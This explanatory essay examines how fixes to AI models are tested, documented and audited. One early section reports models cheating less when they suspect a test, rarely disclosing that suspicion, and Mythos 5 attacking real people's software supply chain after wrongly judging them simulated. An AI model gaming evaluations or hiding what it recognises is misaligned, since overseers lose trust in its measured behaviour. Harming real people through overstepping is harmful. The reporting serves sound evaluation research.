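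OpenAI and Anthropic both report that their corrections spread, OpenAI after rewarding traits and Anthropic after teaching reasons. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* notes that nobody has compared the two approaches directly. They may overlap more than their descriptions suggest, since rewarding a model for explaining its uncertainty and thinking also encourages it to give reasons.

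### When the model suspects a test

All of these results rely on tests, and a model may behave better because it thinks it is in one. Let $s$ be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, $m_1$ its rate of misbehaviour when it does, and $m_0$ its rate when it doesn't. The tester sees

$$M = s\,m_1 + (1-s)\,m_0$$

but users mostly get $m_0$. A correction can lower $M$ by raising $s$ and change nothing else. Training on thousands of artificial traps seems a likely way to do that, because it gives a model a lot of practice with what traps look like.

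A small experiment gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line at the start of the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. With $m_1$ = 7% and $m_0$ = 34%, a patch that raised $s$ from 0.2 to 0.8 would lower the measured rate from 28.6% to 12.4%. The patch would appear to remove more than half of the cheating, but users would notice no difference.

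The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but another of its observations suggests the same conclusion. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of peralice's deliberate traps, yet it cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have flaws.

AI models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, as the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind the warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some of these properties are weakening faster than the institute expected.

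Anthropic looked for cases where internal signs that the model suspected it was being tested were connected to something it chose to do. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company found this in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the suspicion made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can work out $m_0$ from the published results.

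Reading what the model writes doesn't solve the problem either. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

Suspecting that a situation isn't real does not always make a model behave better. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. In other runs it attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing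 is real.

Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret, but testers can help by controlling the model's awareness of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports experiments that directly manipulated this awareness. Covert harmful behaviour increased when the researchers removed it and decreased when they added it. The same method could test a correction by comparing the corrected model with its baseline after removing the awareness from both. Chen and colleagues took a step in this direction with their larger models by rejecting any fix that made the model more suspicious. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the pretraining data can't have included it, although the models might still recognise the scenario as a test.

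## Do prompts and scaffolding written for one model help the next?

A line in the system prompt takes effect as soon as the provider publishes it and stops when the provider deletes it, whereas correcting a model through training takes another training run and is hard to undo. Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, calls the prompt the cheapest route to specialised behaviour, because anyone can adjust it without a training pipeline. The system prompt is therefore the natural place for an urgent fix, and OpenAI used it against both GPT-4o's flattery and GPT-5.5's goblins.

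Prompt fixes also go out of date quickly. Each line addresses a tendency of one model, and the next model may not have that tendency or may follow the line more literally. Sometimes the provider changes the model while the prompt stays the same. Dingler cites a test in which the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 84% on a task and the June version scored 51%, so a company could have seen that drop without changing its prompt.

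### The length limit in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, all outside the model.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | A product setting |
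| Old reasoning cleared from sessions left idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Scaffolding |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | System prompt |

Lowering the effort shortened the model's reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, quality fell slightly and waiting time fell a lot, but users preferred the better answers. A bug in the change to idle sessions cleared old reasoning on every later turn instead of just once, so Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices.

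Only the instruction to write less was a prompt patch. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote more than its predecessor, and Anthropic says the extra text made it smarter on hard problems but used more tokens. The new instruction was to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words", where a tool call is a step such as opening a file or running a command. It also limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

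Anthropic tested the line for several weeks, saw no regressions and released it alongside Opus 4.7. After the complaints, it removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic took the line out.

The size of the harm is uncertain. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how much their scores normally vary, and the worst of many results tends to look worse than it is. The same drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic says the line harmed results in combination with other prompt changes, so it may have been less harmful by itself. The line also applied to Opus 4.6, which had less of the habit it was meant to correct.

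Anthropic now plans to run broad evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, and to keep testing individual lines. It has told its developers to apply model-specific instructions only to the model they are meant for. It will also give changes that might reduce quality a longer trial and release them gradually. These responses are sensible because the original tests lasted long enough but covered too little.

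The reversal may not have removed every instruction to be brief. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports a Reddit user's claim that some were still in the prompt afterwards, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it had removed one line. InfoQ also treats the success of the user's workaround as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the workaround targeted five kinds of failure at once, so it is weak evidence about any one instruction.

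### Lines that nobody explains

Anthropic could explain its length limit because it had written the limit recently. Other companies' prompts contain many lines with no stated reason. *Weird system prompt artefacts*, a February 2026 blog post from nilenso, collects examples from several coding agents. The last column below gives the author's guesses, which the post describes as unproven.

| Agent | Instruction | The author's guess |
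|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Call code changes "edits", not "patches" | The model copies the word from a tool named apply_patch |
| Codex CLI | Never write the tool's name as "applypatch" or "apply-patch" | The model learned older names for the tool in training |
| Codex CLI | Don't tell users to save the file | The model acts as if it were in ChatGPT, where users copy code by hand |
| Cursor | Write "HIGH-VERBOSITY" code even if the user wants concise messages | The model treats a request for short messages as a request for short code |
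| Gemini CLI | Never talk to the user through comments in the code | The model learned from tutorials, or uses comments to think |

The guess about high-verbosity code is plausible because a limit on messages in Claude Code made the programming worse. It is still a guess, since the products and models differ and Cursor doesn't confirm it in the post.

Some of these lines may not be patches. Codex CLI's prompt includes an instruction not to add tests to a codebase that has none, while Gemini CLI's includes one to add tests with new features and bug fixes. These instructions may correct opposite faults in the two models, or the two companies may disagree about good programming. A new employee who had only the prompt couldn't tell which, so they wouldn't know whether the line was safe to delete.

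Companies do remove some lines from their prompts. Claude Code's prompt used to discourage phrases such as "You're absolutely right". According to nilenso, the instruction never worked well and seems to have been removed when Opus 4.6 came out. The author says better training made it unnecessary, but this is also a guess.

### Debt that developers admit to

Technical debt is the later cost of quick fixes that nobody cleaned up or explained. Dingler uses *prompt debt* for technical debt in prompts, such as prompts without owners or tests and phrases whose purpose nobody remembers.

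Aljohani and Do (2025), in *PromptDebt*, measured the part of this debt that developers admit to in code comments such as "TODO: refine the prompt template". They started with 93,142 Python files from projects that use language models, which other researchers had collected from GitHub by January 2024. After discarding irrelevant files and cleaning up the text, they had about 341,000 comments. A trained classifier and a keyword search picked out 6,042 that seemed to admit to a shortcut or unfinished work, and two people sorted a sample of 998 by hand.

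Of those 998 comments, 66 (6.6%) concerned prompts. That was the largest category specific to language models, ahead of settings such as temperature (4.5%) and the frameworks that connect models to other software (4.3%). More than 80% of the sample was ordinary software debt. Aljohani and Do also describe instruction-based prompts as especially prone to debt, because these made up 38.6% of the prompts they classified. But they don't compare this share with how common such prompts are in general, so it may only reflect how often people use them.

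The 6.6% is a share of admitted debt, and most prompt debt probably never gets into a comment, because developers can admit only to problems they know about. Dingler argues that without a specification or a test, a prompt can get worse without anyone noticing, and calls this *silent* debt. The length limit in Claude Code was silent debt for four days, because Anthropic had tested it and had no reason to mark it as a problem.

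Each test of a prompt also costs money, unlike most tests of ordinary code. With 200 test cases, five answers per case and four model calls per answer, checking one edited line takes 4,000 calls. Dingler thinks companies test too little because they see the bill but not the benefit.

Automatic detection can also produce false alarms. In *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026) used a different detector on 159 more recent projects, and 44% of the flagged comments they checked by hand were false alarms. They also found that developers eventually removed about half of all comments admitting technical debt, but only 4.2% of those that were the first to appear in their file.

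### "Let's think step by step"

The prompt line "Let's think step by step" has been in use long enough to follow from model to model. Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added it before each answer from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, the grade-school test from which GSM-Symbolic took its problems. A model that writes down its steps can use each result in the next step, while one that answers immediately has to do the whole calculation before its first word.

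Developers then built the habit into the models. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make o1 reason before answering and, as *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) notes, advised against prompting it to do so. According to *Exstill* (2026), users of OpenAI's reasoning models can now choose an effort level from none to max, and OpenAI bills the reasoning as output. Claude Code has a similar setting, and users noticed when Anthropic lowered it. Reasoning before answering is therefore still valuable, even if the phrase that prompts it often isn't. Stockfish's developers similarly deleted a patch's code but kept its idea.

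Measurements on later models are mixed, and several have problems. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) compared the plain phrase with a longer prompt that added strict rules, such as a ban on outside knowledge. On 100 GSM8K problems, GPT-4o got 88 right with no instruction, 93 with the plain phrase and 97 with the rules. On GPT-5, tested on 1,317 problems, the rules lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 94.0%.

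One of the problems shows why the rules helped GPT-4o. A host has invited 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. The bags cost $2 each, so the correct total is $24. With the plain phrase, GPT-4o subtracted the missing guests a second time and answered $18. The rules prevented this error, but Khan found that they made GPT-5 read problems too literally.

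GPT-4o's gain of four problems could be luck, but GPT-5's loss of about 31 probably isn't. It is less clear which model Khan tested as GPT-5, because the paper lists a preview from October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, reach the opposite conclusion. They tested small reasoning models with the phrase alone and with worked examples, and accuracy improved in 72% of cases. However, their scores without a prompt look far too low. Their smallest model scored 14.4% on the MATH test and 3.3% on AIME 2024, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same model at 84.9% on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and 28.7% on AIME 2024. Many of the unprompted answers contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning, so the prompt may mainly have fixed a set-up in which the model often didn't start thinking. Some scores also fell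 sharply, with one model solving 11 of the 30 AIME problems without the phrase and one with it.

Step-by-step prompts can also do harm by making responses longer. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested many models with the same reasoning prompt on spatial puzzles described in words. At one level, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 10.2% to 42.7%, while Qwen2.5-7B lost 15.6 points. At the level that required answers in a strict data format, most of the open models lost 14 to 27 points, probably because the reasoning left too few tokens for the answer. Mistral-7B's share of correctly formatted answers fell from 70.4% to 7.3%.

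Even where the phrase helps, it makes answers longer. It produced the longest answers of all the prompts in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), and other wordings shortened the reasoning by up to 60% without losing much accuracy. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models that skipped their written thinking. With enough attempts at each problem, they were about as likely to solve it at least once as when they wrote out their thinking, and they used far fewer tokens.

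Telling a current model to reason mostly affects how long it thinks. *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting* (2025) quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-5, in which a phrase like "think hard about this" can send a question to a slower reasoning model. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) cites research in which step-by-step prompts significantly lowered reasoning models' scores on psychology tasks, but it still recommends telling models to think hard. In its example, ChatGPT miscounted a list of references after thinking for less than 5 seconds, then got the number right in a new conversation after about 400 seconds. This is one anecdote, but it fits the general pattern that more thinking time improves answers.

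### A row of slashes

Adding text to a prompt can raise a model's score even when the text has no meaning, so a higher score doesn't show that the model understood an added line and followed it. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) put a long row of meaningless symbols, such as slashes, between the system prompt and the question. Averaged over five runs, all six models did better on both mathematics tests, by 0.3 to 2.6 points on MATH-500 and by 0.2 to 5.2 points on AIME 2024.

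They explain this through *attention*, the part of the network in which each token collects information from earlier tokens as a weighted average. The weights have to add up to 1, so the slashes take a small share from everything else. Because the slashes are identical, they also push every result in roughly the same direction:

$$\text{output}_{\text{new}} = \lambda \cdot \text{output}_{\text{old}} + b$$

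Here $\lambda$ is slightly below 1 and $b$ is the shift caused by the slashes. According to Shi and colleagues, this leaves fewer of the network's internal values close to zero, which strengthens weak signals from digits and operators. They then moved near-zero values away from zero directly, without adding any symbols, and got similar gains. This is fairly good evidence that the gains didn't depend on the meaning of the added text. The size of the gains is less certain, because results varied with the type, number and position of the symbols, and AIME is a small test.

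This matters for small gains from prompts. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) used a program to search for a better version of the step-by-step phrase. The winning version ended with "to be sure we have the right answer" and raised the GSM8K score from 40.7% to 43.0%. A row of slashes can produce about the same gain, although on different models and a different test, so the 2.3 points may not show that asking a model to be sure makes it more careful. Kojima's gains of 30 and 61 points are far too large to explain this way.

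A fair test of a short instruction would compare it with filler of the same length in the same place. Rabe and colleagues ran a similar control by giving tokens the wrong spellings, and most of the improvement remained. Without such a control, an instruction's wording is a poor guide to why it works, which is another reason to be careful with guesses about other companies' prompts.

### Scaffolding for stronger models

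Scaffolding takes much more work to build than a prompt line, so it matters more whether it still helps after a change of model. Its value has clearly shrunk on SWE-bench Verified, a common test in which agents try to fix real faults in open-source software. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, compares models' scores in their companies' own scaffolding and in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program that lets a model type commands. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 63.7% of the tasks with its company's scaffolding and 52.8% with the minimal program. For Gemini 3 Pro, a newer and stronger model, the figures were 76.2% and 74.2%.

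In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether this holds for other kinds of programming. They ran ten models in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, a full product with many more features, and analysed published scores. *SWE-Serve* (2026) tested two leading commercial models on 53 engineering tasks, in mini-SWE-agent and in their makers' own products, Codex and Claude Code.

| Model | Task | Minimal scaffolding | Elaborate scaffolding | Difference (points) |
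|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Fixing faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.8% | 66.4% | +13.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Fixing faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 64.9% | 70.4% | +5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Fixing faults (SWE-bench Pro) | 33.7% | 34.3% | +0.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SWE-Serve | 75.5% | 73.6% | −1.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | SWE-Serve | 75.5% | 69.8% | −5.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Building whole programs (ProgramBench) | 45.1% | 52.5% | +7.3 |
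| Qwen3.7-Max | Building whole programs (ProgramBench) | 42.9% | 51.7% | +8.8 |

The two rows for DeepSeek-V4-Pro are the most informative because they compare the same model in the same two scaffolds. OpenCode added almost nothing to the model's score when it had to fix a fault, but added 7 points when it had to build a whole program. Weaker models mostly did not benefit from OpenCode on ProgramBench, so elaborate scaffolding does not always make up for a model's weakness.

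Hu and colleagues also added features to the minimal program one at a time. On ProgramBench, better tools for handling files raised the two models' scores by 4.6 and 3.5 points. Sub-agents with specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, added 5.9 and 4.5. General-purpose sub-agents lowered scores. Compressing the session history also lowered them, by 4.9 and 3.9 points, although it cut the text the models had to process by more than half.

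The useful features seem to have helped the models investigate sensibly. When Qwen3.7-Max had to rebuild a program called jq with the minimal scaffolding, it ran the original program 133 times and passed 25% of the tests. With all the added features, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. With the minimal scaffolding, it was too hasty in rebuilding a calendar program, and the features raised its runs from 3 to 45 and its score from 62% to 75%. But all models in the study had their reasoning mode switched off, so some of this scaffolding may have replaced thinking that the models could do themselves.

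In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) found that extra scaffolding was much less useful in machine-learning competitions. Within each comparison, every system had the same hardware, model and time limit. By far the largest improvement came from letting the model open files and run code itself instead of sending code to another program. Once the model could do this, different methods of searching for solutions made no significant difference.

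Their simplest agent, which works in one long session with a few tools, won a medal in 55.7% of attempts on 14 tasks. The rate was 45.2% when it could delegate to sub-agents, and 33.3% for three agents that could message each other. On a larger set of tasks, the simplest agent matched or beat four specialised systems with every leading model. The only system to beat it did so with Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, and the difference could be due to chance.

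Adding features can also increase token use without a visible benefit. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, ran 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code agent with the same model. They found no significant improvement in the share of faults fixed, while later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. With only 50 tasks, they could easily have missed an improvement of a few points, but the increase in token use is clear. The project's automatic checks detected none of the documented declines. The title refers to users' habit of blaming the model when a scaffolding update makes an agent worse.

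Scaffolding helps most when a model makes many errors that a fixed procedure can prevent. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote scaffolding for a weaker one, and the best version raised the weaker model's score from 0.489 to 0.912. Stronger target models had less to gain, and the scaffolding could turn their correct answers into wrong ones. Leading models can still benefit in unfamiliar settings. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a procedure called stop-and-report, which improved its average results on ARC-AGI-3 puzzles and on mazes but had only small, mixed effects on command-line tasks.

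Hu and colleagues suggest that scaffolding now helps less with fixing faults partly because companies train their models on that kind of task. If so, models have learned the procedures that scaffolding used to supply, as they did with step-by-step reasoning. In that case, the gain of 7 to 9 points on ProgramBench should also shrink once companies train models to build whole programs.

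## Why do so few fixes get documented, and can they be audited?

A company needs a list of its old fixes before it can find out which ones its next model still needs. A useful entry would be short and take perhaps ten minutes to write. For the letter-counting line in Claude's old prompts, it might record that the model miscounted letters, that somebody added an instruction to number them, how many test words the model got right with and without the line, and that the company should delete the line once a new model does as well without it. None of the leading AI companies is known to publish such a list for its models, and outsiders can't tell how complete the internal ones are.

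### Why the record is missing

Trade secrecy is the most obvious reason. A list of fixes is close to a recipe, and it would spare competitors from finding out for themselves what doesn't work. Some entries would also help attackers, who could try the patched jailbreaks on other models. Both concerns appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with and without some extra safeguards. Anthropic asked another Claude model to compare a draft of the alignment chapter with the company's internal discussions, and told it not to disclose competitively sensitive information or draw attention to ways of misusing the model. The reviewer reported that competitive concerns had limited the detail in a few places.

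But secrecy only explains why the public has no list. A company has every reason to keep one for itself, and inside the company speed is probably a bigger obstacle. In the launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model as soon as it safely could, and that it hoped to narrow them later. That may well be the right choice, but somebody has to remember which measures were temporary. OpenAI has admitted that it said too little in its GPT-4o release notes about what changed.

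Much of the knowledge also exists only in people's heads and chat messages. The Claude reviewer worked from Anthropic's internal Slack channels, which held the vast majority of the discussion of the alignment assessment. Chat is a poor archive because the reason for a change may be spread over several threads, with no link to the data file or reward it concerns. The people who could explain the change also move to other companies.

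Even a careful list of one model's fixes can miss those that arrive from another model through training data. Anthropic says its training data includes text generated by other models. OpenAI's goblins spread from one model to the next in this way. Nobody training the later model had added a goblin reward, so a complete list of that model's own changes would not have contained the cause. To find it, a company would have to trace each dataset back to the model that wrote it, and to the fixes that model had at the time. That is hard within one company and practically impossible when a company trains on a competitor's answers, which Anthropic says others have tried to do with Claude on a large scale.

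### What the weights can't tell

One might hope to skip the paperwork and examine the model itself. But the finished weights contain only the total of everything that training did:

$$W_{\text{final}} = W_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_n$$

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50 and ends at 0.60. A single fix may have raised it by 0.10, or an honesty fix may have raised it by 0.30 before a brevity fix lowered it by 0.20. The final value doesn't show which happened. A company that saved a copy of the model before and after each training stage could subtract one from the other to see what changed during that stage. The difference wouldn't show why anyone wanted the change, or separate the effects of three new rewards that acted together in one stage.

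Working out what a model's weights are for is also much harder than reading a line of code. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe two reasons in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. A single neuron usually contributes to several unrelated features of the computation, so its weights don't belong to any one of them. Researchers can partly separate the features, but these all pass information through the same narrow channel inside the network, so two features can have a large weight between them even though they never occur together in real text. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such connections went unused over millions of tokens. An auditor who found a strong link between "strawberry" and "three" would therefore still have to test whether the link did anything.

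Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has changed its plans partly because of such difficulties. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim used to be to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. This has proven difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety work that should be useful within about 18 months. Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier.

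A model's internals can still help with an audit. Lindsey describes a growing need to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes, and such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Tools for examining the internals could also help check whether a fix gets its effect by making the model suspect it is being tested. They are much less suited to identifying which of last year's changes produced a habit, because that is a question about the model's history.

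### What companies disclose

The standard document about a model is the *model card*, which researchers at Google proposed in 2019 as a short summary of what the model is for, how well it performs for different groups and what its limits are. A *system card* also covers the safeguards and products around the model. System cards have become very long, and the one for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages, but most of those pages describe how the finished model behaves.

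| What a list of fixes would need | What Anthropic's card provides |
|---|---|
| The fault behind each change | Detailed accounts of faults in the finished model, but not of every fault fixed during development |
| The change itself | One sentence on post-training as a whole |
| The score with and without it | Before-and-after results for several safeguards outside the model |
| Side effects | Many regressions, without the reasoning behind the decisions that led to them |

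The sentence on post-training describes it as "substantial" and aimed at an assistant with the values in Claude's constitution. According to the Claude reviewer, Anthropic's staff had expected some of the regressions as likely results of decisions to improve something else. So the company knew about some trade-offs between its changes, but readers of the card learn about the regressions without learning which intended improvements led to them.

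Some fixes are better documented. The model had got worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic says it largely dealt with such problems through its app's system prompt and is working on a fix in training. Readers can therefore tell what the fault was, where the patch is and what should replace it. The card also gives the gain from an update to the safeguards against instructions planted in web pages, but Anthropic doesn't describe what the update changed. Attackers succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5 without safeguards, 6.5% with the existing ones and 0% with the updated set.

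Anthropic is much more forthcoming about its tests. For example, it explains that it switched software for one coding benchmark because the old software ran into 2.7 times as many timeouts at one setting, which made scores noisier. A list of training changes would need entries like this. The card also has its own changelog, which records changes as small as correcting "behaviour" to "behavior".

### Scores for openness

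*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and users. The average score was 40.69 out of 100.

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

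IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, but most of that gain seems to have disappeared a year later. Part of the fall must come from Wan and colleagues substantially changing the indicators and adding companies. Some of it is real, though, because AI21 Labs, whose score is still among the best, no longer discloses its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions as it did in 2024.

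Companies that release their models' weights don't necessarily say much about those models. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which also release weights, averaged 30. The four companies that mainly sell to other businesses got around five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they build their models, perhaps because business customers are better at demanding answers before they sign a contract.

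A company can score very high without listing its fixes. For data processing, Wan and colleagues check whether a company describes its methods and their purpose, which it can do without saying which filter it added after which failure. They also found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests. That disclosure would help outsiders tell whether a model has learned a skill or memorized the answers.

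### What the EU requires

European law comes closer to requiring reasons. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to document the training process, what the model is designed to optimise, and the key design choices, including the rationale and assumptions behind them. The Model Documentation Form in the EU's 2025 Code of Practice has a separate entry for how and why the company made those choices. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must keep the documentation even if they don't sign. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless the model poses a systemic risk.

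The public won't see most of the answers. Companies must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, and businesses that build on the model receive a smaller set of information. The descriptions required on the form are also only a few hundred words long. A company could accurately describe its rewards and training stages in that space and leave out twenty small fixes, because none of them alone is a "key" choice.

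Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher than the others. Most of the gap came from areas such as usage policies, so the gap is weak evidence that the code has made companies explain their training. The code was also very new when they did the scoring.

### A limit that users couldn't see

In June 2026 Anthropic got into trouble over a change it had documented. The company released Fable 5 on June 9 with safeguards covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. When a safeguard detected a suspicious request, an older model answered instead and the user saw a notice. The launch post described all of these safeguards.

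It did not describe a fourth safeguard, which limited how well Fable 5 could help build leading AI models. The system card did, and *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording. The limit covered requests such as designing AI chips or building the software that trains a model across many machines. Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively, and the intervention would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic listed three possible methods, all of which developers also use to improve models: changing the prompt, adding a direction to the model's internal states, and fine-tuning a small set of extra weights.

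This was a deliberate policy. Anthropic explained in the card that speeding up other developers could lead to powerful systems without adequate safeguards. It estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, a tester who sent 1,000 randomly chosen requests would have had only a 26% chance of triggering it at least once ($1 - 0.9997^{1000}$), and would then have had to notice that the answer was worse than normal. But a researcher comparing models on this kind of work could have measured the effect of the limit and reported it as a weakness of the model.

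Critics reacted quickly and angrily. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling it appalling to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of Fast.ai objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic could keep using its best model for AI research while limiting everyone else.

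Anthropic backed down on the secrecy within about a day, and a spokesperson apologised, saying the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic now visibly sends flagged requests in its apps to an older model, and refuses those from other companies' software with a reason. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the restriction itself remained, so Howard's objection still stood. Anthropic now also defended the restriction on national security grounds, such as keeping Claude from optimising chips made by foreign adversaries.

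One argument for hiding this kind of safeguard is that people who want to get around a visible refusal can see which wording triggered it and keep rephrasing until a version gets through. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the detection. Both problems seem less serious than leaving users to wonder whether any disappointing answer is deliberate.

The dispute also shows how documentation of a fix can become harder to find. On June 11 Anthropic replaced the description in the card and noted the replacement in the changelog. The chapter on model welfare still mentions that the first version changed Claude's capabilities while it ran, and that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress. This is useful information about a patch's side effects, but few people would look for it there. Readers now depend on copies such as Willison's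 for the original list of methods.

### Projects that publish their logs

A few projects have kept better records. When Meta released OPT, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in 2022, it also published the logbook its engineers kept during training. Hardware failures during the run led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months, and the prediction error rose sharply several times instead of falling.

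The engineers recorded what they did about it and why. They noticed that the error rose when numbers in the network's last layer grew very large and an automatic scaling factor, which keeps tiny values from being rounded to zero, collapsed. They therefore went back to a copy saved before the collapse and continued with a lower learning rate, which makes updates smaller. Early in training they also lowered the cap on the size of any one update from 1.0 to 0.3. They also recorded that progress stalled when they switched to SGD, an older rule for updating weights, so they switched back.

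An engineer with this record knows what each change was for and could reasonably drop the tighter cap in a new run where those measurements stay healthy. The record doesn't give the gain from each change, because the team was trying to rescue one very expensive run and couldn't repeat it without the fix. A reason written down at the time is still far more useful than the guesses outsiders have to make about why a line is in Cursor's or Codex's prompts.

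Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, goes further by announcing experiments publicly before running them and publishing the code, the live measurements and the failures. While its researchers were training a model with 32 billion parameters, the error spiked repeatedly. They tried to fix this without changing the network's design, and failed. They then added a step that keeps certain numbers in the attention layers from growing too large, and the spikes stopped. Ai2's OLMo project releases its data, code and intermediate copies of its models, so outsiders can rerun a stage of training with one change removed.

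These projects show that engineers can keep a record of fixes even during a large training run, when they are busiest. OpenAI and Anthropic may not be able to publish as much, because they have products to protect and more updates to rush out. But a company could keep the same kind of log privately and show it to an auditor.

### What an audit would cost

Suppose a company has a good list of twenty fixes to one training recipe and wants to know which still do any work. Khatri and colleagues used 16,000 GPU-hours for each run in their leave-one-out tests. The bill at that rate depends on how many combinations the company wants to check:

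| Test | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe, and each fix left out in turn | 21 | 336,000 |
| The same, plus every pair left out | 211 | 3,376,000 |
| Every combination | 1,048,576 | 16.8 billion |

At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, leaving out each of the twenty fixes in turn costs about $1 million. Testing the 190 pairs ($20 \times 19 / 2$) as well brings the total to about $10 million. Each fix can be on or off, so there are $2^{20}$ combinations, and testing them all would cost about $50 billion and take 100,000 GPUs 19 years.

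A large AI company can afford a million dollars, though most universities can't. But that price is for a small model. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on an older type of processor for the RL stage of R1-Zero, so 21 runs of that length would take 2.1 million GPU-hours. Companies have sharply increased their spending on RL since then.

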